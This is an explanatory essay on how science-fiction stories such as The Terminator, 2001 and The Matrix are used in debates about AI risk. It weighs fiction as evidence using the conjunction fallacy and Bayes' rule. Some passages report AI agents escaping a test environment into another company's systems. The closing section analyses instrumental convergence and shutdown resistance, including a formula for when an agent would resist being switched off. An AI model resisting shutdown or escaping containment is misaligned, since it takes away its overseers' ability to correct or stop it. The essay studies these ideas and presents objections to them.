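# Science-Fiction Analogies in the Debate about AI Risk

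## How science fiction entered the debate about AI risk

Science-fiction analogies compare real artificial intelligence (AI) with the machines of plays, novels and films. People use them to explain, support and sometimes mock the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe. The most common analogy is to Skynet, the military computer in James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984) that starts a nuclear war after its operators try to switch it off. Scientists and storytellers had been borrowing from each other long before that film.

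Much of the current debate concerns language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. With further training, they answer questions and follow instructions, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. An AI agent uses software tools to take a series of actions toward a goal. For example, an agent can book a flight on an airline's site instead of explaining how to book it, as a chatbot would.

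Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. *Forget Skynet* (Rojas, 2026) gives the example of a passenger who asks to reach the airport as quickly as possible. A human driver knows without being told that the request does not permit stealing a car or cutting through a playground, but a machine may not know this. A misaligned system pursues its goal in a way that conflicts with what people intended, which requires neither consciousness nor malice. If it also resists correction, writers call it a rogue AI. Misuse is a different danger, in which a person directs the system to do harm and it may do exactly what the person asked.

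### The works people cite

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. Its robots are artificial workers made of synthetic flesh who revolt and kill almost every human. Isaac Asimov, who began publishing robot stories around 1940, disliked that plot and gave his robots Three Laws: a robot must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey orders unless that breaks the first law, and must protect itself unless that breaks either of the others. Many of his stories are about cases where the laws conflict or have results nobody wanted.

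In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship and kills most of its crew. According to Rojas, HAL must give the astronauts accurate information but also hide the mission's purpose from them. In an early screenplay by Kubrick and Arthur C. Clarke, Mission Control blames an "incompatible conflict" between HAL's truth programming and its instructions to lie. By contrast, WTOP News' *AI might be watching you* (2026), an Associated Press list of films, describes HAL as "maliciously" eliminating the astronauts. A comparison with HAL can therefore mean two nearly opposite things, depending on whether the speaker remembers HAL as malicious or as a machine given conflicting instructions.

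Two Cold War films put computers in charge of nuclear weapons. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States hands its arsenal to a computer to keep the peace. The computer joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and rules humanity by threatening to fire the missiles. In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager breaks into a computer at the North American air defence command and starts what he thinks is a game of nuclear war. The computer does not distinguish the game from a real war, and it stops when it works out that nobody can win.

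*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) settled the plot of *The Terminator*. The American military takes strategic defence decisions away from humans and gives them to Skynet, which learns quickly and becomes self-aware. Its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet then attacks Russia so that the Russian counterstrike will destroy its enemies at home, and three billion people die. The Terminators are killing machines in human form, and Skynet sends one back through time to kill Sarah Connor, whose son will lead the human resistance. *The Matrix* (1999) begins after humans have lost such a war. The machines keep people in a simulated world and use their bodies as a source of power.

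"Like in the films" can thus refer to a revolt of exploited workers, a conflict between two orders, a failure to tell a game from a war, a peacekeeping order carried out to a terrible extreme, or an act of self-defence. Only some of these stories need a machine that hates anyone. Interpretations differ even for Skynet. Rojas treats it as the standard story of a conscious machine that decides humans are the enemy, while the Greek newspaper To Pontiki, in *AI* (2026), holds that Skynet acts because people threaten its existence, not out of hatred.

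### From research to fiction and back

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued against the common belief that a machine can produce only what its maker put into it. He pointed to checkers programs that learned from their own games and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play.

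Wiener argued that two things can go wrong. A machine may act so fast that people learn too late that they should have stopped it, which he illustrated with the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carrying water and nearly drowns before his master returns. Or people may give the machine a goal that only resembles what they want, as in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for the death of his son. Wiener also gave examples without magic: a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, that bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody buys, and a war machine, trained on a badly scored war game, that wins by the game's scoring even though the country is lost. He concluded that anyone who starts a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we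 really desire".

This is close to what people now call the alignment problem. The LessWrong forum post *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* notes that the paper overlaps strongly with the forum's own discussions of AI risk. People still use the old stories too. Max Tegmark uses the story of King Midas in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover* to warn that very smart machines that obey people will do literally what people tell them. Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI and other large-scale dangers.

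Film-makers also consulted scientists. Kubrick took advice for *2001* from Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, and from the British statistician I. J. Good. AI researchers thus had some influence on HAL, the film's computer, which many people now cite as a warning to them. Good had argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

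Good's argument reached a wider public largely through Vernor Vinge, a science fiction novelist who taught mathematics at San Diego State University. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* dates his first printed piece on the "Singularity" to January 1983, in the magazine *Omni*. He presented his better-known essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), ten years later at a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor. It predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and Vinge added that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He expected progress after that point to be so fast that existing models of the future would stop working. He chose the name "Singularity" for this reason and traced it to a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann.

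In the essay, Vinge suggested that science-fiction writers had felt the problem first, because those who tried to work out future technology in detail found "an opaque wall across the future", and found it getting nearer. Their experience is weak evidence at best, since they could all have shared the same mistaken assumptions. Vinge also considered Asimov's Laws as a serious engineering proposal. He rejected them because he thought rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. He did not accept that a machine of the kind Good described would be humankind's "tool", any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

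### The Terminator as a press image

By the 2010s, newspapers were using the Terminator in nearly all their coverage of AI risk. "When we first started talking about AI risk," Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". When the institute issued an open letter on AI safety in 2015, Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* called the letter remarkably even-handed and the headlines about it alarmist or plainly false. The institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* describes researchers rolling their eyes at yet another story about robots rising up, illustrated with an evil-looking machine carrying a weapon.

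The use of science-fiction imagery continued despite complaints. When *Terminator: Dark Fate* opened in 2019, researchers at Cambridge, Facebook and Amazon feared that it would mislead the public about the real dangers of AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, told BBC News' *Why Terminator* that the films were "really not coherent" with how people build AI systems. In 2022 a Google employee claimed that LaMDA, one of the company's language models, was sentient. Although LaMDA had no body, the pictures of robot uprising that ran with the story most commonly showed the Terminator, according to LSE's *We need better AI imagery for better science communication* (2022). The Finnish researcher Teemu Roos says in FCAI's *Sci-fi imagery linked to artificial intelligence tells the wrong story* that he warns journalists not to use such images if they want to interview him again.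 Better Images of AI (2023) spent a year consulting more than 100 experts on what images to use instead.

These critics have different worries. The Future of Life Institute thinks the danger is real and that pictures of armed robots make it look silly. Others think such pictures exaggerate the technology. AI as Normal Technology's *Generative AI models generate AI hype* objects that robot imagery hides the fact that AI is a tool without agency, and cites a survey in which 25% of the British public defined AI as robots. "A tool without agency" describes a program that finds patterns in data better than it describes an AI agent.

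American defence officials also invoked the Terminator. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-ranking officer in the American military, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum". According to Reynolds (2023) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Selva asked how anyone would know what was in the mind of a lethal machine with AI. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, wondered how the United States should respond if its competitors went "to Terminators" that made decisions faster, even if they made them badly. Others used the film as an insult. Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green's complaint that the AI safety community seemed split between people with addressable concerns about biased content and people who "saw Terminator too many times".

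In 2026, news coverage of AI again drew on science-fiction films. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and some people called the day of the news "Skynet Day". An Associated Press article carried by WTOP News, *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026), described the fictional Skynet as something that now "looks more like a forecast", but added that the Skynet of the films was not at hand. In September, several warnings came from inside the industry. To Pontiki mentioned the plot of *Terminator 2* alongside an estimate by Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%. On 20 September, NPR's *Cineplexity* devoted its film segment to killer machines. The science correspondent Geoff Brumfiel chose *Ex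 Machina* (2014), in which a robot wins a young man's trust and uses it to escape, because the audience never learns what the machine was thinking. He was not sure the world was headed for the Terminator scenario "just yet".

Drezner, a scholar of international relations, argues that experts and laymen alike fall back on fiction because people judge by the examples that come to mind, and history has very few examples of a new technology threatening to end the world. A single allusion to *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* also calls up an entire future, as the Hungarian outlet Qubit notes in *Az AI-katasztrófáról kész történeteink vannak, de a pozitív jövőt nehezen tudjuk elképzelni* (2026), so nobody has to explain the steps that lead there.

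### Four uses of a story

Much of the disagreement comes from treating every mention of a film as if it served the same purpose. Sometimes a story only illustrates an argument. The argument in Wiener's article would still stand without the enchanted broom, because it rests on the checkers programs and the bottle factory. An illustration can be unclear or in bad taste without making a sound argument unsound.

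A story can also suggest hypotheses that people then have to check by other methods. President Reagan saw *WarGames* the week it came out and asked military leaders how realistic it was, a question that people who knew the computers had to answer.

To argue by analogy is to infer that two things that share some features will also share another. Rojas argues this way when he compares HAL to the OpenAI agents, some of which took increasingly risky steps when they faced tasks they apparently could not solve. The strength of the inference depends on whether the shared features produce the outcome. Persistence in the face of an obstacle might do so, but a red camera eye would not.

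Finally, people use stories as evidence, treating fictional events as if they had been observed. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this mistake generalising from fictional evidence. The NPR host Scott Detrow came close to it, half joking, when he told listeners "we saw the movie" and concluded from Cameron's plot that an AI with too much power will seize control and come to kill you. In conversation, people easily shift from one use to another, and someone who starts by illustrating a risk with Skynet may end up feeling that the story makes that risk more probable.

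Critics and defenders of the comparison disagree about whether the films mislead on anything that matters. Yisong Yue, a Caltech computer scientist quoted in Curtin's *Apocalypse Delayed*, allows that AI could cause a lot of harm but calls many of the films' details about how it might kill people "completely ludicrous". The films could therefore be right about the danger but wrong about the mechanism. Others would drop the image of the rebellious machine altogether. In *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust*, the computing lecturer Simon Thorne argues that the Skynet story rests on a chain of large and unproven steps, while a military AI need only be wrong and trusted to be dangerous. A related view is that the likelier danger is capable AI that does exactly what a state or company orders. It remains an open question whether the obedient tool is a better picture than Skynet, and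 which analogies, from fiction or history, have helped anyone forecast what AI would do.

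## Whether a story can count as evidence about AI

In 2007, Yudkowsky argued against using films as evidence. When he tried to introduce people to advanced AI, he wrote, more than half the time they first mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. Some people laughed when he objected. Others replied that nobody was claiming the films were true, and that a writer who had already imagined the future in detail had saved everyone else some work.

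Yudkowsky grants that hardly anyone believes the films. People who had seen the Terminator series did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of Skynet's attack. He claims that a story can distort a person's judgement even if that person believes none of it.

### What storytellers are trying to do

Even the most careful science-fiction writer has to hold an audience, and the plots that do so differ from likely futures in predictable ways. John Cramer, a physicist who also writes science fiction, described several of these differences in 1990, and the economist Robin Hanson took up the list in 2006 when he asked for a fuller analysis of the genre's biases. A story needs tension, so its technology cannot be too powerful. Readers have to recognise the world, so most authors change a few things and leave the rest much as it is today. Readers also need a small group of characters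 to follow, although thousands of people play key parts in a real revolution. A character also cannot be much cleverer than the writer, which matters a great deal for AI because a novelist who imagines a machine far more intelligent than people still has to think up its plans.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes what he calls good-story bias. Much of what people hear about the future comes from entertainment. If films and novels shape their sense of what is realistic, they will overestimate the probability of scenarios that make a good story, because those scenarios feel familiar. Bostrom asks when anyone last saw a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no successor. That scenario could be much more probable than one in which heroes fight off an army of robots, but it would be dull to watch. Studios rarely make such films, so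 people may conclude that the scenario is too far-fetched to take seriously.

Bostrom presents this as a supposition about how intuitions form, and he cites no experiment on filmgoers. He recommends raising one's credence in boring hypotheses and lowering it in dramatic ones. He expects this correction to shift probability toward catastrophes that would make poor stories, and possibly to raise the overall probability of catastrophe. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* develops the similar idea that a disaster could grow out of interacting social, cultural and natural processes, many of which would not look like a global risk if studied individually.

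### One line through the future

Yudkowsky thinks that even a reader who knew all these biases and tried to correct for them could not use the story as a forecast, because a forecaster divides probability among many outcomes. A storyteller has to choose one, even if the characters don't know what it is. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which the hero boards an alien ship carrying a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%, with the last 5% spread over minor possibilities.

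An author makes many such decisions, and the audience then refers to all of them by one short name. "The Matrix" covers a war between people and machines, the machines' victory, a simulated world and the use of human bodies as a power source. The future will be like *The Matrix* only if all of these things happen, even though asking whether it will be feels like asking one question.

Probability theory has a rule for such cases. The conjunction rule states that two things together can never be more probable than either of them alone:

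P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

The probability that A and B both happen cannot exceed the probability that A happens, because every case in which both happen is also a case in which A happens. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) found that people often break this rule when the extra detail seems to fit. Their most famous problem describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second answer cannot be more probable, yet 85% chose it. Linda's description sounds like that of a feminist, so the longer answer seems to fit her better. When other participants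 were told only that she was a 31-year-old woman, almost all of them followed the rule.

Expert knowledge did little to prevent this error. Tversky and Kahneman asked practising physicians to rank the likely symptoms of patients in five short case descriptions. On average, 91% ranked an unusual symptom combined with a typical one above the unusual symptom alone.

Their experiments on forecasts most resemble the case of films. In April 1982 they asked 245 students to estimate the probability of various events in 1983. In July they put similar questions to 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group judged an outcome alone, and a separate group judged the same outcome together with a possible cause. The table gives the geometric mean of each group's estimates, which a few very high answers affect less than they would an ordinary average.

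| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Judges | Outcome alone | Cause and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | A Soviet invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |

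The forecasters gave an invasion of Poland followed by a diplomatic break more than three times the probability that their colleagues gave a diplomatic break for any reason.

Adding a motive to a statement, like adding a cause, can make it seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman under police investigation and asked students to rank the police's possible conclusions by likelihood. One group ranked "killed one of his employees" lower than another group ranked "killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police", although the longer statement cannot be more likely, because it excludes killings for revenge, self-defence or any other reason. Films about AI also provide motives. Skynet attacks because its operators try to switch it off, and an audience probably finds this easier to believe than an attack with no explanation.

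One objection is that people misread the questions. Someone might take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, which would make the longer answer a reasonable choice. This kind of misreading cannot explain the Istanbul result. As Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy*, each group saw only one statement, so nobody could have read the shorter one as a diplomatic break without an invasion.

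The mention of Poland may also have reminded forecasters of a route to a crisis that the others had overlooked. In that case the detail was useful, and the other group's estimate was too low. But the group that read about Poland had no more evidence about Soviet intentions than the other group, so the difference came from what the wording brought to mind.

Tversky and Kahneman wrote their problems to produce errors, so the percentages do not measure how often people make such errors in daily life. Small changes in wording also reduced the errors. In a problem about age and heart attacks, 65% of students broke the conjunction rule when they estimated percentages, but only 25% did when they estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description. The experiments make it plausible that a two-hour film with causes and motives would have a similar effect, but none of them tested a film.

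### What each extra detail costs

Suppose that a film about AI depends on five details. A government puts an AI system in charge of its weapons, the system comes to resist being switched off, its operators notice too late, it starts a nuclear war, and enough people survive to fight back. Give each detail a generous 70% and assume that they are independent. The probability of the first two together is then 49%, of the first three 34%, and of the first four 24%. For the whole plot it is

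0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.168

or about 17%. Each detail is more likely than not, but the plot as a whole would fail about five times out of six.

The details of a plot are seldom independent. If the first of five details is 70% likely, and each later one is 90% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole plot has a probability of 46%. That is much higher than the 17% it would have if the details were independent and each 70% likely, but still well below the 70% for the first detail alone.

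The 17%, however, is the probability of one particular plot, not of AI takeover in general. An AI system could gain control over people without nuclear weapons or a war. If there were ten mutually exclusive routes to a takeover, each with a 3% chance, a film about any one of them would be a bad prediction, but the chance of a takeover by some route would be 30%. Tversky and Kahneman also warn that people who judge by scenarios tend to favour an outcome that follows from a chain of likely steps over an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways. The conjunction rule is therefore a strong objection to predicting the events of *The Terminator*, but a much weaker objection to the broad claim that people could lose control of AI.

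### Ninety-eight bits out of a hundred

Yudkowsky also objects to starting a discussion from a film. Someone who opens by asking whether AI will put people into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has picked one of an enormous number of possibilities. He calls this jumping to a 100-bit proposition without the 98 bits of evidence needed to locate it.

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Each such answer halves the number of possibilities. Seven bits are enough to pick one number out of 128, because 2⁷ = 128. A lopsided question yields less. *Less Evidence is Better*, which explains the idea through a game of guessing a number, gives the average yield of a question as

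−p log₂ p − q log₂ q

where p and q are the probabilities of "yes" and "no". When both are one half, the yield is exactly one bit. When one answer is already 90% certain, it is slightly under half a bit.

In another essay, *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky applies this to scientific theories. With 100 million possible answers, a scientist needs at least 27 bits of evidence just to focus attention on the right one, since 2²⁷ is about 134 million. This is true even if the scientist calls the choice a hunch, because a hunch that is reliably right must be based on evidence.

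A hundred bits correspond to 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, or about 10³⁰. Ninety-eight bits of evidence would reduce them to four. It would then make sense to ask whether the future will be like *The Matrix*, and a few more bits would nearly settle the question. A person who starts from the film has skipped the evidence needed to get down to four possibilities, which is almost all of the evidence required.

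The figure of 100 bits is only an illustration, and a vaguer claim requires far fewer bits of evidence. For example, "AI systems will gain power that people cannot take back" covers a vast number of futures, including the one in *The Matrix*. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest against people who have a specific film in mind.

Readers of *Einstein's Arrogance* noted that if enough people guess wildly, one of them may hit on the truth without any evidence. But the lucky guesser has no more reason for confidence than the others, and nobody can tell in advance which guess to believe.

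Starting from a film also affects which questions people ask. With *The Matrix* in mind, they wonder who would win a war between humans and machines, and who ought to. They are less likely to consider how many kinds of mind people could build, or how much might depend on how they build the first ones. Yudkowsky complains that journalists would ask him whether the future will be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, Steven Spielberg's film about a robot child. Anyone who picks one of the two accepts that its script is roughly right.

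### Films as remembered history

According to Yudkowsky, people who use films this way treat them as events that happened somewhere else. When he says, "Suppose we build a very smart AI," they ask whether that led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as they might ask about the fall of a medieval city. They know the war is fictional, but it comes to mind easily and takes the place of a historical case. Drezner cites research suggesting that people do not process fiction and nonfiction in fundamentally different ways, which would help explain this.

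Yudkowsky once caught himself treating a novel as evidence. In a discussion of whether connecting brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, someone cited a character from Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* who had advanced technology of this kind but did not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was arguing about someone who had never existed. Vinge might have written the character that way because he expected the technology to disappoint, or because the plot required it.

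How much a film should change anyone's mind depends on how likely people were to make it in either case. Bayes' rule expresses this exactly. Let H be the hypothesis that an AI takeover is likely, and let E be the fact that studios have made many films about one. Then:

odds of H after learning E = odds of H before × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. If E is equally probable in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change.

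Film-makers had good reasons to make takeover films whether or not H is true. A machine revolt provides the conflict that Cramer said a story needs, and Čapek wrote a play about one in 1920, before anyone had built an electronic computer. Suppose the chance of many such films being made was 99% if H is true and 95% if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04. Someone who previously gave H a probability of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) should now give it 10.4%. The films provide about 0.06 bits of evidence. By comparison, an observation ten times as probable if H is true as if it is false would take the same person from 10% to 53%.

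More films of the same kind also add almost no evidence about AI, because people who know that the plot sells should already expect more of them.

### "It sounds like science fiction"

Some critics instead dismiss the claim that AI might escape human control because they recognise it as the plot of a film. Green's jibe about people who "saw Terminator too many times" relies on this reaction.

Bayes' rule also implies that a claim's resemblance to science fiction should lower its probability only if false claims about future technology resemble science fiction more often than true ones do. Writers have been inventing intelligent machines for more than a century, in such variety that almost any accurate description of very capable AI would resemble one of their stories. The likelihood ratio is again close to 1, so the resemblance barely counts against the claim. A reader in 1900 would have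 been wrong to rule out a voyage to the Moon because Jules Verne had written about one.

Part of the appeal of dismissing a claim about AI as science fiction comes from an ambiguity. The argument is roughly that science fiction is unrealistic, the claim is like science fiction, and therefore the claim is unrealistic. If "like science fiction" means "unrealistic", the critic has assumed the conclusion and still has to point out what is unrealistic about the claim. If it means "about the same subject", the conclusion does not follow. Many films about epidemics are silly, but that is not evidence about whether the next epidemic will be serious.

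A more limited objection is sound. If someone fears AI only because of *The Terminator*, that fear is no evidence that AI is dangerous, and anyone who raised their own estimate of the danger because of it should return to their earlier estimate, not a lower one. Critics could also cite Bostrom's advice to lower one's credence in dramatic hypotheses, which he offers as a correction for intuitions that films have inflated. The advice applies less to an estimate based on an argument such as Wiener's or on tests of real systems, although a person who grew up with the films may have trouble separating such an estimate from those intuitions.

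A poor record of dramatic predictions would be a better reason for doubt than a resemblance to a film. To establish that record, a critic would have to collect predictions that sounded like science fiction when people made them and count how many came true.

### What stories can still contribute

Yudkowsky accepts that a writer's choice deserves some weight if it reflects what the writer expects to happen. Hanson, in *The Economics of Science Fiction*, gives a reason to take some writers seriously. Academics mostly avoid the more distant future, because it is hard to discuss rigorously and they do not want to be mistaken for wishful thinkers, so much of the discussion takes place in science fiction. "Hard" science fiction, whose authors try to remain realistic, has a community around it that works out projections from the best current understanding of the world.

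Econlib (2006) quotes a stronger endorsement, in which the economist Robert Fogel recalls his teacher Simon Kuznets saying that readers looking for accurate forecasts from the past would come closest with writers of science fiction. Kuznets used to point out that economists in 1850 wrote that progress had been too rapid to continue, and that economists at the end of the century wrote the same thing. The anecdote is about economists who were too cautious, and it includes no count of the science-fiction predictions that failed.

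A takeover plot is much weaker evidence about AI than its author's opinion, even when the author is well informed. Suppose an author has a 60% chance of expecting an AI takeover if one is likely, and a 40% chance if it is not. Learning the author's opinion directly would give a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, and would raise a 10% probability that a takeover is likely to 14%. Now suppose we know only that the author wrote a takeover novel. Authors who expect a takeover have a 50% chance of writing such a novel, and those who do not have a 25% chance, because it makes a good story. The chance of the novel is then 40% if a takeover is likely and 35% if it is not, so the likelihood ratio falls to 1.14 and the 10% rises only to about 11%. These numbers are invented, but a plot is weaker evidence than an opinion whenever writers also have other reasons for choosing it. Vinge's 1993 essay,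 in which he argued for his prediction and gave dates, is therefore better evidence of what he expected than any of his novels.

Wei Dai, a contributor to the LessWrong forum, offers a different defence of fiction in *Fictional Evidence vs Fictional Insight*. He replies to Yudkowsky that a story can provide insight even when it provides hardly any evidence. By insight he mainly means a hypothesis that a person had never considered but should have given a non-negligible probability. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would not need such insight, because it would already have considered every hypothesis. People consider only a few, and can go badly wrong if they leave out the true one.

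Dai's defence seems to use the example of the 98 bits against Yudkowsky. If most of the work lies in finding the right hypothesis, a novelist who supplies it has apparently done most of the work, but that depends on how the novelist found it. An idea that came from long study of computers may already incorporate a good deal of evidence, while one chosen to frighten an audience incorporates much less and gives the reader one more candidate to examine. One commenter on Dai's post argues that even a silly hypothesis is usually better than a random one, since somebody probably gave it some thought. That may be so, but a hypothesis can be better than a random pick from 10³⁰ possibilities and still be very unlikely to be true.

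In other comments on the post, one reader said that the killer robot in *Terminator 2* gave him an early idea of a machine that pursues a goal efficiently, though he recognised that a real machine of that kind would have ended the film in seconds. Another felt that George Orwell's *1984* had given him an amazingly useful perspective, but later decided that it had made him too paranoid. A third thought that a sane world would get its hypotheses from serious analysis of what could happen. He contrasted *The Terminator* with the "paperclip maximiser", a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything it can reach into them.

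The paperclip maximiser is an invented story, as a film is, but it is also a thought experiment, so its outcome is supposed to follow from premises that the reader can see and dispute. Another commenter observes that physicists learn from imaginary experiments too. The paperclip argument is that an AI whose only goal is paperclips, if it is capable enough, would have no reason to spare people. A reader can answer that engineers would never give a system such a goal, or that it would not be that capable. In a film, the outcome is whatever the scriptwriter decides, and the audience seldom learns which premises it depends on. A film can still serve as a thought experiment if someone writes down its premises and checks each step.

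A commenter on *Learning from counterfactuals* sees no reason to treat fictional evidence differently from real evidence, as long as nobody confuses what it is evidence about. Read strictly, this is close to Yudkowsky's own position. *The Terminator* is good evidence about what happens in Cameron's story, and its success is good evidence about what audiences enjoy, but neither is much evidence about how a real computer would behave.

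The last defence is that real precedents are scarce. Drezner is surprised only that people do not mention the Terminator more often. Scarcity explains well why people cite fiction, but it does not make fiction informative. It is a reason to be less certain in both directions and to look for real cases that are similar in some respects. The best Drezner has seen is "gain-of-function" research, in which biologists make a virus or bacterium more dangerous in order to study it. The comparison may turn out to be poor, but people can test it against what has happened in laboratories.

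## Where film plots match and miss the arguments about AI risk

In a typical film about a machine revolt, a single machine hates people, is conscious, and has a humanlike body. It becomes powerful all at once, in a world that has otherwise hardly changed, and people can still fight it and win. Any of these premises can be wrong while others are right, and *The Terminator* does not contain all of them.

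Much of the dispute over that film goes back to *An A.I. wrote this title*, a 2021 episode of the podcast The Weeds, in which the journalist Matthew Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked Kelsey Piper of Vox whether the danger was real. Piper replied that AI risk does not look much like the film. In her view, stories about robots that come to hate humanity and shoot everyone had damaged serious work on the problem.

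In *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, the pseudonymous blogger skluug (2022) argued that AI risk does resemble *Terminator*, apart from the time travel. Skluug, who claims no expertise, relied on two premises: people may eventually build AI more powerful than themselves, and that AI may not share their goals. Yglesias (2022) took the same side a month later in *The case for Terminator analogies*.

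### Malice

In a 2018 interview with Yudkowsky, the podcast host Sam Harris called the fear of spontaneously malicious AI a cartoon. Yudkowsky agreed that nobody who takes alignment seriously expects computers to start wishing people harm for no reason. Some fictional machines do hate people, such as the one in *The Matrix* that gives an impassioned speech describing humanity as a plague.

skluug quotes the scripts of the first two Terminator films to show that they contain no such hatred. In the first, a soldier from the future explains that the defence computers "saw all people as a threat" and decided on extermination in a microsecond. In the second, Skynet attacks after its operators try to pull the plug. Yglesias notices that these explanations differ. He reads the first as a story about a system that is instructed to eliminate threats and applies the instruction to everyone. In the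 second, the operators really are a threat, because Skynet cannot achieve its goals if they destroy it. The first war comes from a badly specified goal and the second from resistance to shutdown. TNW's *A beginner's guide to the AI apocalypse* (2019) had already described the robots as trying to destroy humanity because people accidentally told them to.

Critics sometimes misremember the films. Dylan Matthews of Vox, in an article arguing that an AI disaster would be "creepier" than *The Terminator*, wrote that people had built Skynet to slaughter people. After skluug pointed out the error, Matthews admitted in a comment that he had not seen the film for a while. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) names *2001* and *Colossus* as films in which machines actively dislike humans. But Colossus's job is to keep the peace, and HAL, in *2001*, has conflicting orders.

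AISafety.info, an introductory website, reports that many people in the field dislike the comparison to Skynet because popular culture sees Skynet as malicious rather than amoral. This objection fits the popular memory of Skynet better than it fits the scripts, but someone who says "like Skynet" cannot count on listeners to remember the dialogue.

### Instrumental convergence

The argument that a machine could turn on people without hating them rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals share the same intermediate aims. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed it in 2008, and Bostrom restated it in 2012. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), Omohundro expected an efficient goal-directed system to improve its efficiency, protect its goal from changes, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, even if nobody programmed it to.

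*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that you cannot fetch the coffee if you are dead. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee therefore has a reason to stay switched on. A paperclip maximiser also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, since it would make fewer paperclips with a different one.

Bostrom combined instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals are largely independent. One of Brooks's objections is that nobody could build a machine clever enough to subvert human society that did not understand the problems it was causing. Under the orthogonality thesis, however, a machine could understand those problems and give them no weight. The economist Bryan Caplan, quoted by Econlib, calls scenarios in which AI turns on mankind "just paranoid",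 because people design AI to serve them, as they bred domestic animals to do. The argument from instrumental convergence concerns what happens if that design fails.

How far an agent would go to avoid shutdown depends on what else it values. Suppose it rates its prospects at V(on) if it keeps running and V(off) if people switch it off. Let s be the chance that resistance succeeds, and c the cost of resisting in the agent's own terms, including any value it places on respecting people's wishes. Resistance is worthwhile to the agent if

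s × (V(on) − V(off)) > c

A medical research system might have a 90% chance of finding a cure if it keeps running and a 10% chance if it is switched off. If resisting shutdown would work half the time, it would raise the chance of a cure by 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. A system that values a cure at 1, cares about nothing else, and loses only a little effort by resisting will resist. One that also counts defying its operators as a loss of 0.5 will let them switch it off, because that loss is greater than the expected gain. Instrumental convergence gives a reason to expect that staying on would serve almost any goal better than being switched off, but it doesn't show how large a loss a system would assign to resisting.

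The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He argues that even if power would help agents achieve many goals, it does not follow that many agents would pursue it, let alone pursue it until humanity permanently lost control. Thorstad says he could use more money but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies the same objection to self-preservation. An agent with several goals may have one that conflicts with staying on, such as respecting human preferences.

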